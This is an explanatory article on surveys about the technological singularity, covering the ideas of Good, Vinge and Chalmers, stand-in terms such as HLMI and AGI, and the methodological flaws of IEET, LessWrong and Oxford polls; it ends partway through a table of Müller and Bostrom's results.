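# Surveys on the technological singularity: predicted dates, intended or accidental onset, and the spread of opinion

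## What surveys on the singularity ask

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. Since the 1970s, surveyors have asked computer scientists, conference audiences, futurists and the general public about it or about milestones on the way to it. Most of the questions are about when the singularity would happen. A few are about whether somebody would bring it about on purpose or it would arrive as a by-product of other work. The predicted dates range from a few years ahead to never. Much of that spread reflects disagreement about the future, but some of it arises because respondents were answering different questions under the same name.

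### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

Most uses of the word "singularity" rest on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress speeds up sharply.

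In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained why the loop should continue past its first turn. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning then applies to its successor. The argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing that we can compare between systems, which a sceptic can dispute. It also assumes that each machine does what it is capable of, but a disaster, a lack of inclination or a deliberate ban could prevent this.

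Chalmers distinguished this from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that machines as capable as humans take over the design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, but Chalmers did not think that the singularity, a term he reserved for Good's loop, depends on it.

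The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into wide use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". He expected runaway progress to follow, because such an intelligence would speed up progress and create still more intelligent entities. He quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based that range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

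### An event, a period or a level of ability

Later writers used the word much more broadly. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change in general, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Another is the moment when technological growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of what Good meant. Sandberg also found confusion over whether the word refers to a point-like event, a process or a long historical trend. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, noted that the singularity lasts a few hours in some accounts and decades in others.

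These meanings cannot all be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 essay on the institute's blog. In its strong form, the accelerating-change school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so we can forecast arrival dates with fair precision. The event-horizon school, Vinge's, holds that we cannot predict the future once smarter-than-human minds exist. The intelligence-explosion school expects progress to leave the old curves once technology can improve the intelligence that creates it. Extending today's curves to 2099 therefore contradicts both of the other schools.

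Survey respondents can give a single year for the singularity if it is an event, but if it is a period they have to choose between its beginning, middle and end. Two people who picture the same history can therefore give answers decades apart. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that "we are now in the singularity" and described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. In Vinge's sense of the term, the singularity requires superhuman intelligence to exist first.

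The narrower term, "intelligence explosion", is better defined, though not completely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews with 25 researchers from companies and universities, defines it much as Good did, as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same, faster and better each time. The interviewees remained divided over whether it will happen. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes versions of this loop by what AI must improve. In the first, AI systems improve only software. In the second, they must also improve chip technology, and in the third, chip production as well. Training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory, so each version could start at a different date and run at a different speed.

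### Vinge's four routes, and intention

Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence, some of which require more intent than others. The onset of a singularity is intended if a person or organisation set out to bring it about, and unintended if it is a by-product of work done for another purpose.

The first route is a computer that people deliberately build to be intelligent. Good, for example, opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. On the second route, a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity. Engineers connect computers to move data, and none of them need to intend to create a mind.

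The third route is an interface between humans and computers so close that the user in effect becomes superhumanly intelligent. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and he observed that in most cases the developers, who want a better workstation or search tool, do not recognise their work as such. He thought the internet might lead to the singularity before anything else on his list. In the fourth route, scientists find biological ways to improve the human intellect. They would intend to make people more intelligent, but not necessarily to start the runaway that might follow.

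An onset can be intended and still come as a surprise, as when a laboratory working towards a superhuman machine gets one ten years early. Vinge expected the triggering event to be a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined them protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. Competition makes it even harder to classify an onset as intended or accidental. Vinge argued that every advance in automation confers such an advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. If so, each company or government intends its own next step, but the singularity may result from many such steps that nobody chose as a whole. A person can intend the research, the machine or the intelligence explosion, and a later section discusses each separately.

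The usual survey question is about when some machine will exist. A respondent who answers "2045" may be thinking of a planned project or an accident, and the answer doesn't show which. Many questions also mention only machines, which leaves out what Eden called the other singularity, in which humans merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves.

### The stand-ins: HLMI, AGI and superintelligence

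Many surveyors avoid the word "singularity" because it is so contested. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They deliberately left out "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because either term would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they should perhaps have said what "most" meant.

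Other surveys use the term HLMI but define it differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the stage when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's definition requires only that machines perform most professions to a typical human's standard. A machine could meet that definition years before it met the 2024 one, so a difference in HLMI dates between the two surveys need not reflect a change of opinion.

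Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches human ability across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Chalmers distinguished three levels. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and his "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step needs a separate argument and a separate time estimate. Chalmers allowed decades for each of the two upper steps and mentioned people who expect the last one to take days. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were also unsure how long superintelligence would take to follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance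 within thirty.

A date for HLMI is therefore not a date for superintelligence, nor a reliable date for the start of an intelligence explosion. The explosion could start earlier, because Good's loop needs a machine that is good at designing machines, and such a machine might exist well before one that can also wire a house, as HLMI defined by Grace and colleagues must. It could also start later, because machines might do every human job while progress continued at an ordinary pace.

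Forecast dates depend on which milestone a survey asks about. Müller and Bostrom report an earlier poll by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, who asked 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI about three milestones. The respondents' 50% dates were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for the Turing test (passing as human in conversation) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The same people answered on the same occasion, so the fifteen-year range comes from the milestones alone. Comparisons across surveys are harder to interpret. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) compares the HLMI date of 2047 from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey with the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus for the first general AI system, which was 2033 in June 2025. These two forecasts use different definitions, but they also come from different people at different times.

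Even stand-ins for the singularity that look equivalent can produce very different forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* and others when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and did not know its cause. The answers might have been affected by the order of the questions, since the occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and two further jobs, or by the fact that, unlike the tasks question, it did not tell respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed.

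### Three ways to ask for a date

In the simplest surveys, respondents give one year for the singularity. This is quick, but the answers are hard to interpret, because someone who thinks the singularity is as likely as not by 2050 and nearly certain by 2100 could honestly give either year.

A second form of question offers a choice of periods. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 participants, 23 chose one of the periods within the next fifty years, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The median answer was therefore "more than 50 years", but the data can't give a more precise date because that option covers both 2060 and the year 3000.

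In the third form of question, each person names three years. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and then asked by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist. The three years show a person's uncertainty as well as their best guess. But the answers are conditional on the opening assumption, so someone who expects a war to halt research in 2035 has to leave that expectation out. Surveyors can also name the years and ask for the probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave each version to half of their respondents because earlier surveys had shown that people give later forecasts when the years are fixed.

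### Disagreement, doubt and averages

How much survey respondents disagree about the date of the singularity is different from how unsure each of them is. For example, three hypothetical respondents could each be almost sure of a different date, or they could agree completely while all being unsure.

| Respondent | First case: years for 10% / 50% / 90% | Second case: years for 10% / 50% / 90% |
|---|---|---|
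| Ruth | 2034 / 2035 / 2037 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 |
| Omar | 2049 / 2050 / 2052 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 |
| Inge | 2064 / 2065 / 2067 | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 |

In both cases, the median, or middle, answer for a 50% chance is 2050. In the first case, people's answers are spread over thirty years, and each person's uncertainty spans three years. In the second case, everyone gives the same answers, and each person's uncertainty spans seventy years.

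A summary can hide the difference. In the first case, the medians of the columns are 2049, 2050 and 2052, which makes the group look sure of the date, although its members' forecasts are decades apart. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three points and then took the mean of all the curves. Applied to the first case, that method gives roughly a one-in-three chance by 2040 and two in three by 2055, which makes the group look unsure, although none of its members are. To show disagreement between people, surveyors need another measure, such as the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

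If Inge changes her 50% year in the first case from 2065 to 3000, the median stays at 2050, but the mean rises from 2050 to about 2362, centuries away from all three answers. Real answers are also skewed toward late years, because respondents can place a future event in the distant future but not in the past. Müller and Bostrom's form offered years from 2012 to 5000, and for a 50% chance of HLMI the median was 2040 and the mean 2081. If Inge answers "never", the median can still be 2050, with "never" counted as the latest answer, but the surveyor can't calculate a mean without dropping her. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages, so those averages describe only respondents who named a year.

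## Polls of futurist readers: IEET and LessWrong

Some of the polls that use the word "singularity" come from websites for people already interested in future technology. Two of these sites, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) and LessWrong, polled their readers more than once. IEET is a think tank that calls its politics "technoprogressive", meaning that it welcomes new technology but wants public policy to make it safe and share out its benefits. LessWrong is a discussion site about rationality where AI is a frequent subject. Both sites' polls were informal, and their flaws are unusually easy to see because organisers and readers argued about them in public.

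### The 2009 IEET poll: counting ticks instead of readers

In *On Being a Skeptical Transhumanist* (September 2009), Treder invited IEET readers to judge a list of futurist predictions. Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and Treder wanted to know how critical his readers were of the movement's main themes. He asked them both to say whether they agreed with each statement and to say which were "most likely". Someone who thought every prediction improbable would tick nothing under the first instruction, but could tick the least improbable ones under the second.

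Four days later, Treder (2009) reported in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* that only 6% of respondents so far agreed that "a technological singularity is certain to occur before the middle of this century". He took this as a sign that IEET readers were healthily sceptical. After a reader, Andrew Sisk, suggested that he had misread the figures, Treder added a correction at the top of the post. The polling software reported how many readers had agreed with each statement relative to the others, not the percentage of readers who agreed with it.

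Suppose 100 readers take such a poll and may tick as many statements as they like. The table shows two invented sets of answers that would both appear as 6%.

| | Readers tick few statements | Readers tick many statements |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 100 | 100 |
| Ticks for all statements together | 150 | 500 |
| Ticks for the singularity statement | 9 | 30 |
| Share of ticks | 6% | 6% |
| Share of readers | 9% | 30% |

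The share of readers who ticked a statement equals its share of all ticks multiplied by the average number of ticks per reader. Treder did not give that average, so nobody can convert his 6% into a share of readers. Among people who ticked at least one statement, the share was at least 6% and could have been several times higher. A thorough sceptic might have ticked nothing, which would not affect the percentages.

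About one in ten ticks went to the claim that "the first person to live a thousand years has already been born", more than went to the singularity statement. Treder reported that predictions about uploading human personalities to computers, reviving cryonically preserved people and ending scarcity within fifty years also got less than a tenth each. Small shares are normal when ticks are spread over many statements, and adding another popular statement to the list would have made these shares smaller without anyone changing their mind.

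Even a correct count of readers would not have shown how many expected a singularity by 2050. The statement was that one was "certain", so a reader who put the chance at 90% would have had good reason not to tick it. Treder acknowledged that many of the statements deliberately stressed certainty, because he thought too much futurist discussion did the same. The poll tested how many readers would endorse a dogmatic claim.

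KDnuggets' *Singularity* (2009), a poll from the previous month on a website for data-mining specialists, avoided the counting problem by giving the number of votes next to each percentage. One answer, that machines will become smarter than humans and that a worldwide ban on AI research is impossible, got 63 votes, or 44%, which implies a total of between 142 and 144 votes. Unlike the IEET statement, this answer also touches on whether people could prevent the singularity. Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any ban. But someone who thinks a ban is impossible might expect either a deliberate project or an accident, so the 44% can't be assigned to an intended or an unintended onset.

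### The 2011 poll: smarter-than-human AI

Two years later the IEET asked its readers, "How soon will machine intelligence surpass human intelligence?" The question did not mention a singularity. These are the results that IEET (2011) published:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It has happened already | almost 15% |
| Within the next three or four decades | 54% |
| In a hundred years or more | about 11% |
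| Never | about 10% |
| Don't know | 11% |

These answers exclude one another, so readers had no reason to choose more than one. If each reader chose one, the share of ticks equals the share of readers, which avoids the problem of 2009. However, the two polls do not show that belief rose from 6% to 54% in two years, because they measured different things. The 6% is the share of ticks for a statement of certainty about a singularity. The 54% is the share of people who expected smarter-than-human AI, including any who were only slightly more confident of that answer than of the alternatives.

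The published answers leave a gap between four decades and a hundred years. The five shares add up to about 101% because of rounding, so hardly anyone can have chosen a date in that gap. The form may not have offered one, in which case a reader who expected smarter-than-human AI in 2075 had to choose an answer that was too early, one that was too late, or "don't know". The gap matters because many of the LessWrong readers discussed below gave dates inside it.

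The IEET found it surprising that almost 15% thought machine intelligence had already surpassed human intelligence. These respondents may have been joking, or they may have had a narrow kind of intelligence in mind, since computers were already far better than humans at arithmetic and chess. Either way, their answers show how much depends on the definition, because the question did not specify what a machine had to surpass people at. Together with the 54% who expected it to happen by mid-century, they make up 69% of respondents. If they are excluded for misunderstanding the question, the 54% become about 63% of the remaining respondents, including those who didn't know.

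The IEET's readers were not typical of the public. Earlier in September 2011 the institute had published another reader poll, in which a plurality of those under 35 expected radical life extension to keep them alive "for centuries at least". Darnovsky (2011) blamed "selection bias" in the subtitle of *Immortality in Our Lifetime?*, a commentary on that poll. The same objection applies to the AI poll, because people who read a website about emerging technologies usually do so because they think such technologies matter, and only some of them vote.

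### The 2012 Terasem survey

The IEET's managing director, Hank Pellissier, ran a larger survey in July 2012 with funding from Terasem Movement Inc. It had 49 questions and drew 818 respondents in nine days. Pellissier (2012) reported in *Transhumanists* that 56.5% predicted "accelerating progress, then Singularity" for the next 50 to 100 years. Another 25.8% expected slow human progress, 13.3% expansion through the solar system within a century, and 1% expansion through the galaxy within fifty years. Fewer than 4% expected human extinction.

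The options overlapped. A person could easily expect a singularity that then leads to settlements throughout the solar system, but had to choose one or the other. The singularity option also assumed that progress would accelerate first, so someone who expected a sudden breakthrough after decades of slow progress had no suitable answer. The 56.5% covers any singularity up to about 2112. A separate question asked when the singularity would arrive, and Pellissier published those answers in another part of the series.

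Pellissier reported that one supporter announced the survey to about 12,000 contacts on Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and another to 5,000 Facebook friends and 3,500 subscribers. Amara Angelica, a futurist editor, declined to link to it because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methodology. About 90% of the respondents were male, more than half were under thirty, and more than a quarter worked in computing or mathematics. When supporters recruit through their own networks, a survey can describe those networks, but getting 818 responses instead of 80 doesn't make it more representative of anyone else.

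### Hughes's 2013 audience survey

In 2013 the IEET surveyed its audience about politics and technology and reported more than 400 responses. Of the respondents, 48% called themselves technoprogressives. Of those, 91% were men, and half had a master's degree, a doctorate or a professional degree.

The survey asked whether people supported "singularitarianism", in a list of movements that also included environmentalism, animal rights and trade unions. The published reports contain no question about when the singularity would occur or whether it would be intentional or accidental. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) breaks down the answers by political and philosophical group. Almost half of all respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither.

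The groups in the following table overlap, since respondents could choose several labels for themselves.

| Group | Share supporting singularitarianism |
|---|---|
| Transhumanists | about two thirds |
| Technoprogressives | 63% |
| Radical leftists | 58% |
| Everyone except radical leftists | 45% |
| Leftists who were not transhumanists | none |

Hughes had expected the left to be wary of the singularity, because prominent libertarians had embraced it and some of them expected it to solve inequality and climate change. The high figure for radical leftists contradicts this expectation. He suggested that they liked the idea of a sudden rupture leading to a new social order, an idea with a long history in revolutionary politics. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask for reasons.

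It is also unclear what the supporters believed. Hughes pointed out that singularitarianism implies belief in a future event, but not "when or what that event might be". Supporters also did not necessarily expect a good outcome, since some singularitarians think every singularity except their preferred one would be disastrous. By comparison, transhumanism in the same survey was associated with support for a range of concrete proposals, such as cognitive enhancement and radical life extension.

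The survey item closest to a predicted date was the statement "Emerging technologies will cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2050." Agreement with it was more closely linked to support for singularitarianism than agreement with any other statement, but only 52% of supporters agreed, compared with 31% of everyone else. If supporters made up about half the sample, roughly two in five respondents agreed, and more than a third of those who agreed did not support singularitarianism.

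The statement combines several claims, and a respondent who rejected any of them had reason to disagree with the whole. The 52% therefore does not measure the share of singularitarians who expected a singularity by 2050. A supporter who expected the singularity in 2060 would disagree because of the date, one who expected a gradual singularity in 2040 would disagree with "abrupt", and an optimist might object to "cataclysmic". Conversely, a person who feared engineered pandemics could agree with every word without believing in a singularity.

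In his commentary, Hughes described people who regard other human projects as pointless compared with "bringing a quick and positive Singularity", which would be an intended onset. He thought that people overestimated the chance of a very fast takeoff and that an accumulation of social effects was far more likely, which would leave more room for democratic control. The survey results don't show how many respondents belonged to the group he described, or how many shared his doubts about it.

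The IEET ran another audience survey a few years later. *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes, 2017) lists fourteen statements that together identify a technoprogressive. One predicts that automation and other innovations will reduce the share of people in paid work in the coming decades, but none is about a singularity.

### The LessWrong census

LessWrong's census asked readers for the year of the singularity. In 2009 the median answer was 2067. The mean was the year 9899, which the write-up attributed to one person who had entered 100,000. A single answer of that size could raise the mean that far only if about a dozen people answered the question. If more did, others must have given very late dates too.

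The 2011 census drew 1,090 responses, 89% of them from men. The median date for the singularity was 2080, and the organiser again dismissed the mean as useless. This time he also published the quartiles, 2050 and 2150, so the middle half of the answers spanned a century. The answers were more spread out after the median than before it, since the later quartile was 70 years away and the earlier one 30.

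These dates were later than those in the IEET's poll of the same year. About a quarter of LessWrong respondents named 2050 or earlier, while 69% of IEET respondents expected smarter-than-human AI by about mid-century or thought it already existed, though LessWrong readers were hardly less interested in AI. The difference could come partly from the polls' different milestones and partly from their answer formats, since LessWrong readers could type any year, including those between 2051 and 2110, for which the IEET reported no answers. These effects cannot be separated from a real difference of opinion between the two audiences.

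A 2007 poll by Klein also produced earlier dates. *AI Timeline Surveys*, AI Impacts' list of surveys about human-level AI, gives the poll's median as between 2030 and 2050, with 888 participants. AI Impacts classified the participants as "Futurism?" and recorded the median separately from its columns for 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities.

### Did the year 2100 pull the answers later?

The median singularity date among LessWrong respondents was thirteen years later in the 2011 survey than in the 2009 one. Some readers suspected anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. In the 2011 census, a question about risks to human survival mentioned the year 2100 shortly before respondents gave a year for the singularity.

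The first 104 respondents saw the year 2100 before giving their date. The organiser then changed the order of the questions, so later respondents did not. He compared the two groups with a t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is large relative to the scatter of the answers. The difference was small, not statistically significant, and in the opposite direction from what anchoring would predict.

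This is weaker evidence against anchoring than it appears. A t-test compares means, and the organiser had just called the mean useless because of some people's very high answers. If a group's answers otherwise average about 2080, a single answer of 100,000 raises the mean by about 99 years in a group of 986, and by more than 900 years in a group of 104. Unless the organiser removed the extreme answers first, the test had little chance of detecting an anchoring effect of ten or twenty years. Comparing the two medians would have been more informative.

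The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because the organiser didn't assign people to them at random. People who answer a survey in its first hours are probably more regular visitors than those who answer weeks later. If regular visitors expected an earlier singularity, this difference could have hidden a real anchoring effect. The test therefore doesn't rule out anchoring, though it gives no evidence for it. The thirteen-year shift could equally have come from a change in who answered.

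### What year should a doubter enter?

Respondents also disagreed about what the census question meant. Many people are unsure whether a singularity will ever happen, and the early wording let them handle this doubt in two ways.

On the first reading, a respondent assumes that there will be a singularity and names the year *Y* before which it has a 50% chance of happening, so that P(before *Y* | ever) = ½. On the second, the respondent makes no such assumption and names the year for which P(before *Y*) = ½, with the chance that a singularity never happens included in the other half.

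Consider a hypothetical respondent with these beliefs:

| When the singularity happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 30% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 10% |
| 2200 to 2400 | 10% |
| After 2400 | 10% |
| Never | 40% |

A respondent who puts the total probability of a singularity at 60% would answer 2100 on the first reading, because half of that 60% falls before 2100. The same respondent would answer 2400 on the second reading, because the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until then.

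On the second reading, someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 45% has no correct year to give and must write "never" or leave the question blank. For someone who puts it just over 50%, the correct answer is the year by which nearly all of that probability has accumulated, which may be thousands of years away. One LessWrong reader worried that a single such person could ruin the mean. An entry of 100,000 may therefore be a joke or a literal answer to the question.

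The first reading has a different drawback, because its answers leave out doubt about whether the singularity will happen. Someone who thinks it has a 5% chance of happening, and would come around 2040 if it did, enters 2040, and the results don't distinguish this person from someone who is certain of that date. Several readers still preferred the first reading because it shows when people think the event would come. A survey that uses it needs a second question about whether the event will happen, or the median date will make the group look more convinced than it is.

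Nobody knows how many people chose each reading in 2009 and 2011. The 2011 upper quartile of 2150 may reflect people who expected a late singularity, people who doubted it would happen, or both. If many respondents used the second reading, the median will also be later than if everyone had used the first.

### Later polls

The 2012 census removed the ambiguity by telling respondents to use the first reading. The clearer question made the answers harder to compare with those of earlier years, since the new wording alone could have shifted them towards earlier dates. The organiser's report for that year omitted the singularity question, though he released the raw data. A reader who analysed the data had to remove entries such as 2147483647, 1800 and 30. The first is the largest whole number that many computer programs can store in a standard format, so it was probably a joke or a way of saying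 "never". The person who entered 30 may have meant thirty years from then. Cleaning such data involves deciding what people meant, and treating the very late years differently could change the mean by centuries.

A more recent poll, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, ran on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members overlap with LessWrong's. It asked by what year AI would do the intellectual tasks of human experts, by what year the singularity would occur, and by what year the world would become "crazy". Examples of "crazy" included economic growth of more than 10% a year and AI disrupting one's personal plans. Asking about these separately improves on the IEET's 2011 question, which left respondents to decide what surpassing human intelligence involved.

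The poll asked people for their median year, with "an even chance of happening before or after". Like the early LessWrong censuses, it left unclear whether respondents should assume that a singularity will happen. The phrase suggests they should, because it mentions only "before" and "after". But the scale also included "never", which, without that assumption, is the right answer for anyone who thinks a singularity is less likely than not.

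Respondents chose one of 21 positions, which were unevenly spaced in time. The first five were the years from 2026 to 2030, the middle one was 2050, and the last four were 2200, 2300, "later" and "never". This let respondents be precise about the near future, but it makes averages of the positions misleading. For example, the position halfway between 2030 and 2100 is 2045, while the average of the two years is 2065. A person with no firm opinion might also choose a position near the middle, and would then appear to predict a date around 2050.

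The forum's software was not made for questions about dates, and it caused trouble, as the IEET's had in 2009. A comment on *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* noted that the software had labelled one prediction "70% 2026", although the respondent had not given 2026 a 70% chance. The commenter suggested that people write out their forecasts in words, such as a 50% chance by 2029, and the respondent added the year. Another participant did not know how to answer. He found it hard enough to think about the next twenty years, let alone the more than 275 that the scale covered, and put the chance of AGI by 2035 at less than one in 10,000.

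## The Oxford polls of 2011 to 2013

Between 2011 and 2013, researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford, ran two polls, mainly of academics, many of whom worked on AI. Neither questionnaire used the word "singularity". Both asked when human-level machines would arrive, and the second also asked how soon superintelligence would follow.

### The Winter Intelligence conference, January 2011

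Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed out the first questionnaire at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011. According to the institute's programme, that day's talks included Bostrom on how to control a superintelligence, Yudkowsky on "friendly AI", and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis on how to build AGI. A workshop on the intelligence explosion followed the next day. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%.

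HLMI here stood for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can substitute for humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents named three calendar years, assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress.

| Chance of HLMI | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest year given |
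|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

People agreed fairly closely on when HLMI would become a real possibility, and hardly at all on when it would be nearly certain. The middle half of the answers covers ten years in the first row and 150 in the last. Two respondents thought HLMI impossible. Three more put the chance that it would ever exist between 50% and 90%, so they had no year to enter for 90%. (Anyone who looks the figures up in AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* will find 2015 as the lower quartile for a 10% chance. That is a slip, since 2015 was the earliest answer.)

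Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from other fields. AI Impacts thinks the respondents probably expected AI sooner than equally expert people elsewhere, because a conference on the effects of AI attracts researchers who believe those effects are near. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt", partly because some people had come in groups and presumably shared their views, so their answers may not have been independent.

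### Who would build it, and the accident under "other"

Sandberg and Bostrom next asked what type of organisation was most likely to develop HLMI first. Respondents gave a probability for each of industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open source project, and "other (please specify)". Industry, academia and the military received the highest probabilities, with no statistically significant difference between them. One participant remarked that government AI draws on industry and academia.

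Every box except "other" was for a kind of developer. Someone who expected a company to produce HLMI by accident while improving a search engine could enter that under "industry", but the answer would look the same as one predicting a planned corporate project. Respondents could record the accident itself only under "other". The entries there included "accidentally produced from a narrow AI project" (narrow AI handles only one kind of task), the finance industry, "unknown" and "unattributable".

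Respondents generally gave "other" a small probability, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish the probability given to the accident entry. It is also unknown how many of the people who chose industry or academia had an accident in mind. The entry is evidence that the idea was in circulation in 2011, but one cannot infer from a low total for "other" that respondents thought an accident unlikely.

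Respondents also named milestones after which they expected HLMI within five years. Many chose a machine comparable to an animal or a child, such as a rat-level machine, an emulated monkey or a "toddler AGI". Others chose machines that do research, such as a human-level AI researcher or an AI that writes a world-beating chess program. These research milestones resemble Good's feedback loop, except that the loop comes before HLMI instead of after it. One person thought the milestone had already passed, reasoning that otherwise nobody would have funded such a discussion.

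### How brain-like the first system would be

Of the 32 people who answered a question about the design of the first HLMI, 8 thought it would be extremely close to biology, 12 substantially inspired by biology, and 12 completely artificial, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish this from an even split. If the three options were equally popular among such people, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in ten. But 32 answers are too few to reliably detect a moderate preference for one option.

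The question has some bearing on whether the onset would be intended or accidental. The option closest to biology was whole brain emulation, copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail to reproduce what it does. That seems hard to do by accident, although a laboratory might do it for medical reasons and start an intelligence explosion without meaning to. A completely artificial HLMI could be either the goal of a project or a by-product. The respondents were not asked about accidents, but they were divided over a matter that affects how likely an accident is.

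Respondents also gave probabilities for how good or bad the consequences would be, and the totals were highest at the two extremes. Many individuals gave substantial weight to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, so the pattern did not simply reflect a division between optimists and pessimists.

### The Watson question

One forecast could be checked within a month. Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, was due to face the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in a match to be broadcast from 14 to 16 February. Respondents gave it a median 64.5% chance of winning, with answers ranging from 30% to 90%. Watson won with $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

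The respondents had some evidence, because Watson had won a short practice round three days before the poll, as Rashid (2011) reported in *IBM's Watson Supercomputer Beats Humans in Jeopardy Practice Match*. One respondent mistook this round for the real match and asserted that Watson had already won. The claim may have been true by luck, since the Associated Press (2011) reported that the real match was taped in January, possibly before the poll.

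According to the science writer Berwald, 53% of respondents to an open poll on IBM's website expected Watson to win. This is the share of people who picked Watson, whereas the Oxford figure of 64.5% is the median probability respondents gave to a Watson win, so comparing the two does not show that the conference audience were better forecasters.

A single result is weak evidence about anybody's judgement. Suppose three forecasters give Watson a 90%, a 64.5% and a 50% chance of winning. The first forecast made Watson's win 1.8 times as probable as the third did, and the second made it only about 1.3 times as probable as the third did. It would take dozens of such questions to separate good judgement from luck. Skill at forecasting a quiz a few weeks away, between known contestants, would also have to carry over to forecasting an invention decades away. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant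 correlation between people's Watson estimates and their HLMI dates, although with 35 forms and a strict test they could have detected only a strong one.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

For the second poll, in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom emailed about 550 people in four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were mostly theorists, often critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second had attended at least one of two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, and most did technical work. The third were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth were the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

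The table shows each group's median answers. The last two columns give the probability of superintelligence within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, assuming that HLMI will exist.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
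| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
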